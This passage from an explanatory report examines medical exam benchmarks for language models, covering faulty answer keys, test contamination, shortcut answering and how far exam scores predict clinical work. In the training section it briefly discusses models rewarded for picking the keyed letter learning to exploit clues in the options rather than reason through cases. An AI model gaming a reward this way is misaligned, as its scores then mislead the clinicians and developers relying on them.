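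In eight attempts at each question, gpt-oss-120b never chose the keyed answer on 8.4% of the questions, and on 6.6% it chose the same other option every time. Random guessing among four options would miss the key all eight times on 10% of the questions, since (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.10, but it would produce the same wrong option all eight times on only about one question in 22,000. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the questions the model missed.

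The 8.4% of questions that gpt-oss-120b missed include both bad keys and questions that were too hard for the model. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, missed the key on only 5.6% of the same questions, so it must have reached the key at least once on a third or more of the questions that gpt-oss-120b missed. Many of those keys are probably right, although Qwen3.8-27B may have reached some of them by luck. A few misses were counted only because an answer ran past the length limit.

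The model did barely better against its own answer keys. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write new exam-style questions with answers and then answer the questions afresh. For 7.7% of them, it never gave the answer in its own key. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation here, so presumably many of these questions are ambiguous or have a wrong key.

Dropping the questions that gpt-oss-120b missed removed 16,420 items from the public question pool. Many of them had faulty keys, but others had correct keys and could have taught a new model knowledge that gpt-oss-120b lacked. Physicians would have to review a sample of the dropped questions to tell the two groups apart.

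The filter also lets some wrong keys through, because a question needs only one match in eight tries. If the model picks the wrongly keyed option with probability p on each try, the question passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 34% for p = 5% and 57% for p = 10%. The new model then trains on an argument for the wrong option.

A clinician also audited 60 items from an earlier version of the corpus and rejected 10 of them. With so few items, the true rejection rate could be from 9% to 28%. All 60 came from the machine-written parts of the corpus, so the audit did not cover the keys in MedQA or MedMCQA. The most common complaint was ambiguity (10 items), followed by factual errors (6). The team then had the model redo answers that had been cut off, and began dropping questions if the model never reached the answer in the key.

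Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two other language models screen 200 items from each of the final corpus's four parts. Weighted by part size, one model flagged 12.2% of the corpus and the other 9.7%. In the part with the public questions, they flagged the label in 1% and 4% of items respectively. These screens are rough. On the clinician's 60 items, each model found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four invented statements. Both flagged most of the items the clinician had rejected for some problem, but they also flagged 17 and 11 respectively of the 50 the clinician had accepted.

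### Test questions in the training data

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also searched their training data for questions from the benchmarks they planned to use. This is called decontamination, and they did it in two stages:

1. A program flagged every training example that shared a run of eight tokens with a test question.
2. It then lined up the flagged example with the test question, token by token, and removed the example if no more than half of the text differed.

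The first stage alone would remove too much, because exam questions share many stock phrases. The second stage keeps most long questions that have only a phrase in common, and still catches lightly reworded copies. Thoroughly rewritten or translated copies would go undetected.

The search removed 4,113 of the 216,285 examples in the public question pool, or 1.9%. Of these, 2,856 matched MedMCQA, 1,000 matched PubMedQA and 126 matched MedQA. (Some examples matched more than one benchmark.)

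The number of PubMedQA questions in the pool equals the size of the expert-labelled set, so the pool probably contained the whole set, including the 500 test questions. A developer who downloads PubMedQA and trains on all of it would also include the test questions by accident.

The 2,856 MedMCQA matches are for the development split, which has 4,183 questions. If each match were to a different question, they would cover more than two-thirds of the split. Many are probably matches to reworded versions of the same question in MedMCQA's own training split, which were too different for Pal and colleagues' 90% similarity rule to catch. Some may also be false alarms, because "Which of the following is the most common" is already eight words long and can make up more than half of a one-line question.

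Decontamination of this kind covers only the medical training data, not the starting model's pretraining data, which outsiders usually can't search. Shao and colleagues tested indirectly for contamination in the pretraining data by having a model complete a question from its first half, then using Levenshtein distance to measure how closely the second half matched the original. The median similarity was 20–25% for OpenAI's models and considerably higher for several models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Some of these public-weight models reproduced questions from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, with over 95% of the characters right.

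A near-perfect match is strong evidence that the model saw the question in training. Moderately high scores are harder to interpret, and Shao and colleagues traced some of those on MedMCQA to standard medical terms. A low score is only weak evidence that the model didn't see the question, because a model may remember the answer without being able to recite the question.

### What faulty questions do to a score

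A model that always picked the medically correct option would lose the 2.9% of questions in MedQA's test split that have a wrong key. If it had to guess on the 3.8% that lack information, it would get a quarter of them right, and it might match the key on half of the 0.7% that are ambiguous. Its expected score would then be 100 − 2.9 − 2.85 − 0.35 = 93.9%. If it could always work out the missing information and the intended answer, it would score 97.1%. The highest score that medical knowledge alone can explain is therefore between 94% and 97%.

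Freyer and colleagues' best configuration, at 96.86%, is near the top of this range. It missed 40 questions, and by the physicians' count about 37 have a wrong key. It probably matched some of the wrong keys and made some mistakes of its own, though nearly all its misses could have been on questions with wrong keys. OpenEvidence's Darwin scored 100%, so it must have matched every wrong key in the set, unless the company had corrected or removed them beforehand.

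A three-point gain in a model's score can come from the sound questions, the faulty ones, or both. Let f be the share of faulty questions, a the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and b the rate at which it matches the key on the faulty ones. Its score is (1 − f)a + fb. With f = 7.4%, a three-point gain means that a rose by 3/0.926, or 3.2 points, if b stayed the same, or that b rose by 3/0.074, or 41 points, if a stayed the same.

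A model that goes from 70% to 73% is very unlikely to have done so by matching more faulty keys, so most of the gain must come from sound questions. Near the ceiling, faulty keys could quite possibly explain a gain of that size. A model that gets every sound question right scores 94% if it matches 19% of the faulty keys, and 97% if it matches 59% of them. The three-point gap between these two models is not evidence of a difference in medical knowledge. Training on MedQA's own training questions could produce such a gain, because they probably share the test questions' errors and conventions.

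Doing this calculation properly for MedMCQA requires a physicians' count of its faults. The 8.4% from the MeditronFO corpus can't replace that count, because it includes questions that were merely too hard for gpt-oss-120b. It also comes mostly from mock tests, and the real exam questions used for scoring may have better answer keys.

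## Can a model answer exam questions for the wrong reasons?

A model can match the answer key on a sound question without working through the medical problem. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) gave three models from 2025 the answer options from medical exam questions without the questions themselves. The models typically chose the option marked correct 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

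It is harder to tell how much such shortcuts contribute to a model's score when the model can also read the question. Most tests alter the question and check whether the score falls, but the altered question may simply be harder, and people's scores might fall too.

### Clues in the form of a question

Elimination is the most familiar shortcut. A test-taker who can rule out three of four options can answer correctly without knowing why the fourth is right. On easy questions, noticing which option belongs to the right category can be enough. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) groups exam questions by how hard human examinees find them. In the second-easiest group, the wrong options (called distractors) come from the same domain as the right one, such as other arteries of the neck, so matching by category no longer works.

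The wording of the options can also hint at the answer. One question in ReMedQA asks which step a heart muscle cell most directly needs to relax. Three of the options are influxes of sodium or calcium, and the correct one is an efflux of calcium. Someone who knows nothing about heart muscle might well pick the odd one out. Exam writers' habits can give hints too. About one in six questions in the second-easiest group is about talking to patients, and the correct option has the doctor draw out the patient's own account before giving advice.

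An answer option's position matters if the correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters, or if a model favours one letter. In the datasets Cocchieri and colleagues used, D was the correct option least often.

The last kind of clue is an association between a stock phrase and a diagnosis. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "pneumonia" because "productive cough" and "fever" often occur with that word in its training data. This is less clearly a shortcut, because those symptoms do suggest pneumonia and doctors rely on the same association. It leads to mistakes when the model answers "pneumonia" despite another finding in the case that suggests a different diagnosis.

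### Questions about an invented organ

A model that scores 45% from the answer options alone and 90% with the question may not use shortcuts once it can read the question, so these scores don't show that half its accuracy comes from shortcuts. It may also have recognised the options because it saw the questions during pretraining.

For *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ, the Glianorex, so that models could not rely on memorised facts. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the account into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in total. The team then tested models on the questions, in English and French, without showing them the textbooks.

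The models averaged 63.8%, while two physicians who answered 100 of the English questions got 27% each, about what guessing would give. DeepSeek-V3, the one model the team examined more closely, scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with the options alone, so it kept nearly half of its advantage over guessing without the question. Option length doesn't seem to have been the clue, because the options it chose were not significantly longer or shorter than the others.

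Some of DeepSeek-V3's written explanations refer to exam technique. One explanation is that specific answers are "often correct when other choices are generic". Others apply facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented one, which sometimes gave the right answer. This is arguably reasoning by analogy rather than an exam trick. The explanations are weak evidence of how the model chose its answers, because a model can produce an explanation that has little to do with how it made its choice.

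The main weakness of the test is that language models wrote the questions. The correct options may have a style that other language models pick up and physicians don't. The physicians also said they had guessed, and people looking for clues in the wording might have done better. Still, no medical knowledge of the Glianorex exists, so the result shows that models can score far above chance on exam-style questions without knowing the relevant facts.

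Griot and colleagues also found that models with higher MedQA scores tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, with MedQA accuracy accounting for about 60% of the variation. They suggest that better pattern recognition may explain part of the progress on MedQA, but a generally more capable model would probably do better on both tests anyway.

### Reordered and added options

Warner and colleagues ran most of their multiple-choice benchmarks three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with the order shuffled. In their main example, Grok 4, a model from xAI, had an 11-point gap between its best and worst runs on M-ARC, a small and difficult question set. Because a model's answers can vary from run to run even when the order stays the same, the team repeated the test without shuffling, and the gap shrank to 2 points. For GPT-5.1, the gap was 5 points with shuffling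 and 3 without, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 5 and 2. Option order therefore seems to have a large effect on Grok 4's score on this set, but little effect on the other two models' scores. Smaller models were generally more sensitive to order than larger ones.

They also used Medbullets, a question set that comes in four-option and five-option versions. Adding a distractor and shuffling the options lowered some models' scores considerably, again mostly those of smaller models. A small fall is expected. If a model reliably answers a share k of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4 with four options and k + (1 − k)/5 with five, a difference of (1 − k)/20. When k is 60%, the difference is 2 percentage points. A much larger fall means that the new option or the new order caused the model to miss questions it would otherwise have got right.

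Bias towards a letter can also make a model look worse than it is. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* found signs that models favoured the letter used in the prompt's example of the answer format. The team switched to a simpler instruction and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers. The average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, though much of that gain may come from better formatting. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-122B, barely changed, going from 75.8% to 75.1%.

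Giving the same answer every time doesn't show that a model has knowledge, since a model that always chose A would also be perfectly consistent. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) asked five small models the same questions in five wordings. Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate. On 77 of 200 MedQA questions, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

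### Replacing the right answer with "none"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. All six models did worse on these 68 questions than on the originals. The two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, fell the least, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%.

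Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should keep its score. But exam questions usually ask for the best option, such as the most likely diagnosis or the next step, while the altered version requires the test-taker to decide that the best remaining option isn't good enough. In their example, the missing answer is "Reassurance", and a test-taker who wanted to reassure the patient might settle for the mildest remaining option. Doctors might do this too, but the study didn't test them.

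The Polish exam team made the same change on a larger scale, and their results suggest that some models avoid the "none" option. MedGemma-27B scored 75.7% on the original questions from Poland's final medical exam, but 10.2% when "none" was the correct answer. Random guessing among the five options would have given 20%, so a lack of knowledge alone wouldn't explain such a low score.

Microsoft's MediPhi had the opposite bias in Polish. Its score on the same exam rose from 33.5% to 61.0%, apparently because it overused the "none" option. In English, its score fell from 63.4% to 20.1%. Since "none" is correct in every altered question, a model that always chose it would score 100%. Both tests would be more informative if they included questions where "none" is an option but is wrong.

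*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes another version of this test, which alters only the questions a model has already answered correctly. This helps separate fragile knowledge from missing knowledge. But some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses, so the score would probably fall a little even if the changes made the questions no harder.

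### Questions rewritten without the usual options

Some Polish exam questions list numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options, such as "1, 3 and 4". The Polish team removed the combinations and asked for all the true statements. On the final medical exam, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell from 84.0% to 62.8%. The team also removed options of the form "answers C and D are correct" from other questions, so that models had to select every correct answer. Across these two changes and the "none" version, Qwen3.5-122B's average fell from 77.3% on the original questions to 47.0%.

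Much of this fall probably comes from the stricter task, in which a model gets the mark only if it selects exactly the right set of statements. If it judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole set right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. When the options list combinations of statements, it can often eliminate the wrong ones by being sure of only two or three statements, which is also how students answer these questions.

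Some models may also have struggled with the answer format. Gemma-3-12B's score fell to 2.6% on the Polish statement questions and 41.3% on the English ones. A gap that large between two versions of the same exam is more likely to come from formatting than from medical knowledge. The team notes that some models produced long, meaningless numbers when their output was restricted to digits.

Open questions avoid both problems, but someone has to grade the answers. The Polish team used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the judge. Qwen3.5-122B again did best, averaging 63.1% across the exams. To check the judge, medical experts graded a sample of 743 answers from four other models. The experts accepted 220 and the judge accepted 270, so the judge seems slightly lenient overall.

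Cocchieri and colleagues tested 11 models on seven versions of each question: the original, an open-ended version, and five altered multiple-choice versions. The altered versions put the right answer at D, removed the option letters, used Roman numerals instead, asked for the three wrong options, or replaced the right answer with "none". GPT-5-mini's accuracy averaged 84.4% over the seven versions, but it answered all seven correctly for only 58.0% of the questions. That share was 65.9% for MedQA and 39.1% for MedMCQA, whose short questions give a model less information.

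This measure is strict, because failing only the hardest version of a question counts as much as failing six versions. If GPT-5-mini's errors had been spread at random, it would have got all seven versions right only about 30% of the time. It did better than that, so its errors must have clustered on certain questions. When a model changed its answer only once, it was usually on the "none", wrong-options or open-ended version. New labels and positions seem to have mattered less.

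Smaller models often did better on open questions than on the altered multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what shortcuts would produce. A plausible wrong option can mislead a weak model more than it helps.

Medical tuning did not reliably make models more stable. Of the three medical models tested, two got all seven versions of a question right less often than the models they were tuned from. The third, Llama3-Med42-8B, did so more often than its starting model, at 12.9% compared with 8.9%.

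### Questions with the image removed

Gu and colleagues tested models on 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer properly without the image. The text was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it often declined to answer.

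The team then replaced the four distractors with options from unrelated questions. With the image, GPT-5's score rose to 90.9%, since the new options were easier to rule out. Without the image, it fell to 20%, so the clue must have been in the original set of options. GPT-5 may have seen the question before, or it may have identified the most likely of five related diagnoses. A doctor could also beat chance on the original options by choosing the most common disease, and the team concedes that guessing from so little text is "not unreasonable".

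In another test, the team replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a distractor, which made the distractor the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. This could mean the model had learned to connect the question with its old answer, although the team acknowledges some of the new images may be harder to read.

Reordering the options had a less convincing effect. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, or ten questions, without the image and gained 4.6 points with it. Chance could produce changes of that size in a set of 175 questions.

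### Which sentences do doctors and models rely on?

A model could also get the right answer from details that a doctor would consider irrelevant. For *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) had 36 physician trainees answer exam-style questions and mark how relevant each sentence of the case was. The researchers kept only the labels from trainees who had answered correctly, which left 1,300 usable questions.

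Hao and colleagues used ContextCite on three models to estimate how much each sentence contributed to the model's answer. They asked a fourth model, GPT-4o, to label the sentences itself. The models agreed with the trainees on 45% to 66% of the highly relevant sentences. These figures are hard to interpret. If the trainees marked half of the sentences in a case as highly relevant, choosing the same number at random would already give 50% agreement. ContextCite's estimates are also imprecise, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge.

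The researchers then deleted the sentences that the trainees had considered less relevant and asked the questions again. A model that had relied on those sentences should now get some questions wrong. GPT-4o missed 2% to 7% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, depending on the dataset, and the much smaller Qwen-14B missed 9% to 19%. But GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose on all four datasets, including by 10.2 points on a set of difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, so the deleted details had led it to wrong answers more often than to correct ones. The trainees also did better on the shortened questions.

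The shortened questions were easier partly because the trainees had already chosen an answer when they marked the sentences. They tended to keep the findings that pointed to that answer and discard those that pointed elsewhere. A doctor with a real patient has to decide which findings are relevant before knowing the diagnosis.

### Human scores and newer models

Only two of these tests include human scores on the altered or invented questions, and few of the models date from 2026.

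| Test | Human scores | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Options only, and seven versions (Cocchieri and colleagues) | None | GPT-5-mini, 2025 |
| Invented organ (Griot and colleagues) | Two physicians, 100 questions | DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 |
| Shuffled and added options (Warner and colleagues) | None | GPT-5.2, late 2025; MedGemma 1.5, January 2026 |
| "None" as the right answer (Bedi and colleagues) | None | DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, early 2025 |
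| "None", statement sets and open questions (*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*) | None | Qwen3.5, 2026 |
| Missing image (Gu and colleagues) | None | GPT-5, 2025 |
| Irrelevant sentences removed (Hao and colleagues) | Physician trainees, 248 questions | GPT-4o, 2024 |

The "none" test is the clearest example of an earlier result that also appears in a newer model. Qwen3.5-122B's score on the final medical exam fell from 88.3% to 52.8% when "none" became the right answer. The Polish team did not test the leading commercial models because of cost, and those may do better.

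Larger models are usually less affected, but the Polish results are mixed. Qwen3.5-122B kept about 61% of its original score across the three alterations, while Llama-3.3-70B kept only 34%, less than the much smaller Llama3-8B (46%).

### What a shortcut means for training

The answer key gives the correct option but not the reasoning that leads to it. Warner and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, partly on MedMCQA questions with a reward for choosing the correct option. The model gets the same reward whether it reaches that option by careful diagnosis or lucky elimination, so training makes both more likely.

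A model won't necessarily learn to rely on shortcuts. If it gets 90% of a certain kind of question right by working through the case and 45% by looking for clues in the options, working through the case earns twice the reward. The risk of learning shortcuts is greatest on questions the model doesn't understand, where working through the case may do no better than guessing, at 25%, and looking for clues earns more reward.

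Tests on the Glianorex, an invented organ, give some evidence that a model can get better at exam questions without learning the relevant facts. Griot and colleagues tested Meerkat-7B, a medical model made by training Mistral-7B only on multiple-choice questions. It did better than Mistral-7B on the English Glianorex questions, though not on the French ones. Meerkat can't have learned any facts about the Glianorex, so it probably got better at answering exam questions. But some of its training questions, like the Glianorex questions, were machine-written from textbooks, so it may have done better because it was used to questions of this kind.

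Developers can shuffle the options during training so that position is no longer a clue, but the wording of the options stays the same. Rewarding the right letter also discourages a model from responding that the answer can't be determined. GPT-4o's refusals to diagnose from a missing image were probably the safest responses in that test, but they would have received no reward under this kind of training.

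## Do exam scores predict performance in clinical work?

They do to some extent. A model that scores well above another on MedQA will usually beat it on other medical tests too, especially if those tests resemble exams. Exam scores are a much poorer guide to how well a model finds information in a text, questions a patient or helps a member of the public decide whether to see a doctor.

### What a licensing exam shows about a person

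A licensing exam tests whether a future doctor has the basic knowledge needed to practise, but it is only one of several checks. Senior doctors also watch medical students question and examine patients during their training on hospital wards, and newly qualified doctors work under supervision.

A written exam can leave many abilities untested because, in people, certain abilities occur together. A student who can diagnose a patient from a written case can almost certainly also hold a conversation, notice that a patient is confused and remember what the patient said five minutes ago. Researchers can also check whether people who do well on exams do well in their careers. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 study that compared USMLE scores with long-term professional success.

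A language model has not trained on a ward, and abilities that usually occur together in doctors may not do so in a model. It may answer questions about rare diseases more accurately than most doctors and still omit an obvious question when interviewing a patient. Alaa and colleagues see "no compelling reason" to assume that the exam serves the same purpose for models as for people. These concerns are a reason to check exam scores against clinical work, but they don't show that the scores are uninformative.

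### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers want to measure things such as intelligence or depression that they cannot observe directly. Medical ability in a language model is similar. Alaa and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that psychologists look for:

- Criterion validity means that the score predicts something outside the test. For a depression questionnaire, this could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis. For MedQA, it could be a model's accuracy on real patients.
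- Content validity means that the questions cover the whole subject. A questionnaire that asked mostly about sleep and appetite might predict diagnoses quite well, but it would neglect low mood.
- Construct validity in the narrower sense means that differences in scores come from differences in the ability itself. The scores should agree with other measures of the same ability, and should not agree with measures of unrelated ones.

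The last requirement is hard for MedQA to meet because a model that is good at medicine tends to be good at many other things.

### MedQA questions matched with hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA's criterion validity with records from a large academic medical centre. For each question, they searched for ten doctors' notes that mentioned the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in the assessment and plan. They then compared each model's accuracy on the exam questions with its accuracy on the matching patients, for whom the model was given no answer options.

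The first three columns of figures below come from their results. The last is an estimate of β, a model's accuracy on patients whose question it got wrong. The model's overall accuracy on patients is mα + (1 − m)β, where m is its MedQA accuracy and α is its accuracy on patients whose question it got right. This can be solved for β.

| Model | MedQA | All matched patients | Patients whose question it got right (α) | Patients whose question it got wrong (β, estimated) |
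|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

All seven models did worse on the patients than on the exam. Alaa and colleagues also point out that α is only slightly higher than the overall accuracy on patients, and conclude that a correct exam answer predicts little. But the overall figure includes the patients counted in α, so β is the better comparison. For four of the seven models, α is more than twice β. The individual questions therefore seem to carry real information about similar patients, perhaps because some diseases are easier to recognise in both settings. (The estimate assumes that every question counts equally.)

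MedQA does much worse at ranking the models. For the models in the table, Spearman's rank correlation between MedQA and the patient cases is about zero, on a scale from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For n models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Llama 3 was second from last on MedQA and first on the patient cases. GPT-4 was second on MedQA and second from last on the patient cases, but it often gave no answer to the hospital notes, so its score on them may not reflect its medical knowledge.

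Seven models are too few to settle the question, and Alaa and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They also concede that matching by the answer may be a poor way to find similar patients. For example, a note can mention a drug because the patient has taken it for years, which makes the note a poor match for an exam question about when to start that drug.

To test content validity, researchers used a program to count the medical concepts in MedQA questions and doctors' notes. The notes contained far more concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision at hand. Compared with the notes, MedQA also had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

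### The correlation across 702 clinical evaluations

The best evidence that exam scores are informative comes from *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025). They collected 702 published results for 85 models on 195 clinical tasks, from 168 studies that each tested at least three models. For each task, they compared the models' ranking with their ranking on various benchmarks. MedQA had the highest average rank correlation with the clinical tasks, at 0.59.

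They also report Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret. It is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. MedQA's tau of 0.52 means that, ignoring ties, the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The correlation varied widely with the type of task:

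| Type of task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients' questions | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management of a patient | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from a text | 0.28 | 13 |

Many of the "clinical" tasks resembled exams. About two-thirds of the 702 results came from multiple-choice questions, and 39% came from quizzes or the board exams that doctors take to qualify as specialists. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 for tasks taken from board exams and 0.54 for those based on vignettes. But it was still 0.55 when people rated the models' answers, compared with 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks, so a shared format can't explain most of the correlation.

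General model quality probably explains a lot of the correlation between exam scores and clinical performance. The models range from early 7-billion-parameter ones to GPT-4o, and the later and larger ones are better at almost everything. Suppose general quality correlates at 0.8 with exam scores and 0.7 with clinical performance. In a simple linear model, the two would then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, even if they had nothing else in common.

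Kim and Yoon's results for non-medical benchmarks fit this explanation. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a rank correlation of 0.540 with clinical performance, and HumanEval, a programming test, had 0.524. MedMCQA had 0.539 and PubMedQA only 0.390. GSM8K scores correctly predicted which of two models would do better at clinical work about 73% of the time, three percentage points less often than MedQA scores.

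If exam scores correlate with clinical performance because generally better models do well on both, the scores can help a hospital choose between a weak model and a strong one. But the correlation doesn't show that raising a model's MedQA score by training it on exam questions will make it better at clinical work. Kim and Yoon found that medically tuned models did not do substantially better on the clinical tasks than general-purpose models of similar size. They suggested that overfitting to exam-style or textbook material may be the reason, but did not test this.

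The 0.59 figure is also less precise than it looks. The studies compared an average of 3.6 models per task. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, so Kim and Yoon estimated them from the others. Their search ended in January 2025, before most reasoning models came out. The correlation is probably weaker among current models, because their MedQA scores are bunched near the ceiling.

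A smaller study that tested more models per task supports the general finding. In *EHRNoteQA* (2024), three clinicians rated how well 19 models answered questions about hospital discharge summaries. The correlations between their ratings and the models' MedMCQA scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.74, depending on the clinician and the type of correlation.

*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* sensibly recommends using benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify putting one into use. It notes that some health AI systems with high accuracy on past data failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark results helped patients.

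### Exam cases turned into conversations

An exam question gives the test-taker all the findings at once. To measure how much this helps, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, turned 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA, into simulated consultations. Their test, CRAFT-MD, has three steps:

1. A language model plays the patient. It has the vignette and answers questions in everyday language.
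2. The model under test asks about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history until it is ready to give a diagnosis.
3. Another language model checks the diagnosis against the correct one. It agreed with medical experts 93% of the time.

With four options to choose from, GPT-4 diagnosed 82.0% of the cases correctly from the vignette and 62.7% after a conversation. Without options, its accuracy was 48.6% from the vignette and 26.4% after a conversation. GPT-3.5 and two small open models also did worse in conversation.

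Johri and colleagues then had a program condense each conversation into a paragraph, using only what the patient had revealed. With these summaries and four options, GPT-4 scored 66.9%. So about 4 of the 19 points it lost in conversation came from the facts being scattered over many turns. Most of the other 15 came from facts the patient never revealed.

GPT-4's questioning only partly explains the missing facts. The model's instructions didn't mention examination findings or test results, which exam vignettes often include and which may settle the diagnosis. But GPT-4 also failed to ask about things it should have. Dermatologists reviewed 180 conversations about skin diseases, 45 for each model. They judged that GPT-4 had taken a complete history in 71% of its conversations and had gathered enough to point to a single most likely diagnosis in only 53%.

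The fall in accuracy without options has a similar complication, because some vignettes fit several diagnoses without them. Dermatologists, however, did about as well on the skin cases without options (87% correct) as with them (86%). They worked from the written cases, so the study has no human score for the conversations.

These models are old, and newer ones may well ask better questions. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the same method to neurosurgery board questions and again found lower accuracy in conversation. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes a similar test, AgentClinic-MedQA, in which models hold a conversation and use tools. The test's developers found that a model's MedQA score did not predict its result on AgentClinic-MedQA.

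### Members of the public using chatbots

Real people are less reliable than simulated patients, which answer every question and have the whole case in front of them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves in scenarios such as having a sudden severe headache. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

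When the models received the scenarios directly, their answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right action 56.3%. But in each of the three groups that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right action. The control group gave the right action about as often as these groups and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

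Participants often left out important symptoms, so the models' responses included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. Participants then had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggested conditions, only about a third of which were correct, and they often chose wrong ones. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model's response advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

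Bean and colleagues also gave the three models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Some of these comparisons are noisy (tinnitus, for example, had only six questions), but noise can't explain the large gap between the models' scores and their users' results.

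The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is also a problem for CRAFT-MD, which can show whether a model asks good questions, but probably not how a worried person would answer them or what that person would do with the advice.

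The participants weren't ill and were paid £2.25 each, so they may have made less effort than real patients, but that applies to the control group too. A more serious limitation is that the models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask more follow-up questions or give clearer advice, and only another study with real users could show whether those changes help.

Doctors may have similar difficulties. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with access to a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

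### Tasks from hospital work

Doctors also write notes, reply to messages and fill in forms, and none of this appears in MedQA. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) presents a set of tests meant to cover such work. Twenty-nine clinicians reviewed its list of 121 tasks in five categories, and the set contains 37 benchmarks. These include MedQA and MedMCQA, but 12 of the 13 new benchmarks use real health records.

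The nine models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, scored as follows on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Category | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

Models did especially badly at calculating medical values from patient notes, assigning billing codes and writing database queries. They did best at extracting specific information from clinical notes.

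Communication and note writing involve a lot of free text, which other language models graded, while many of the diagnostic benchmarks have a fixed correct answer. Because the scoring differs, the table doesn't show that models communicate better than they diagnose.

Scores on exam-style questions partly predicted which models would be among the best at writing clinical documents. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were among the best at both tasks. GPT-4o was among the best only at the exam-style questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only at the documents.

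### HealthBench and rubric grading

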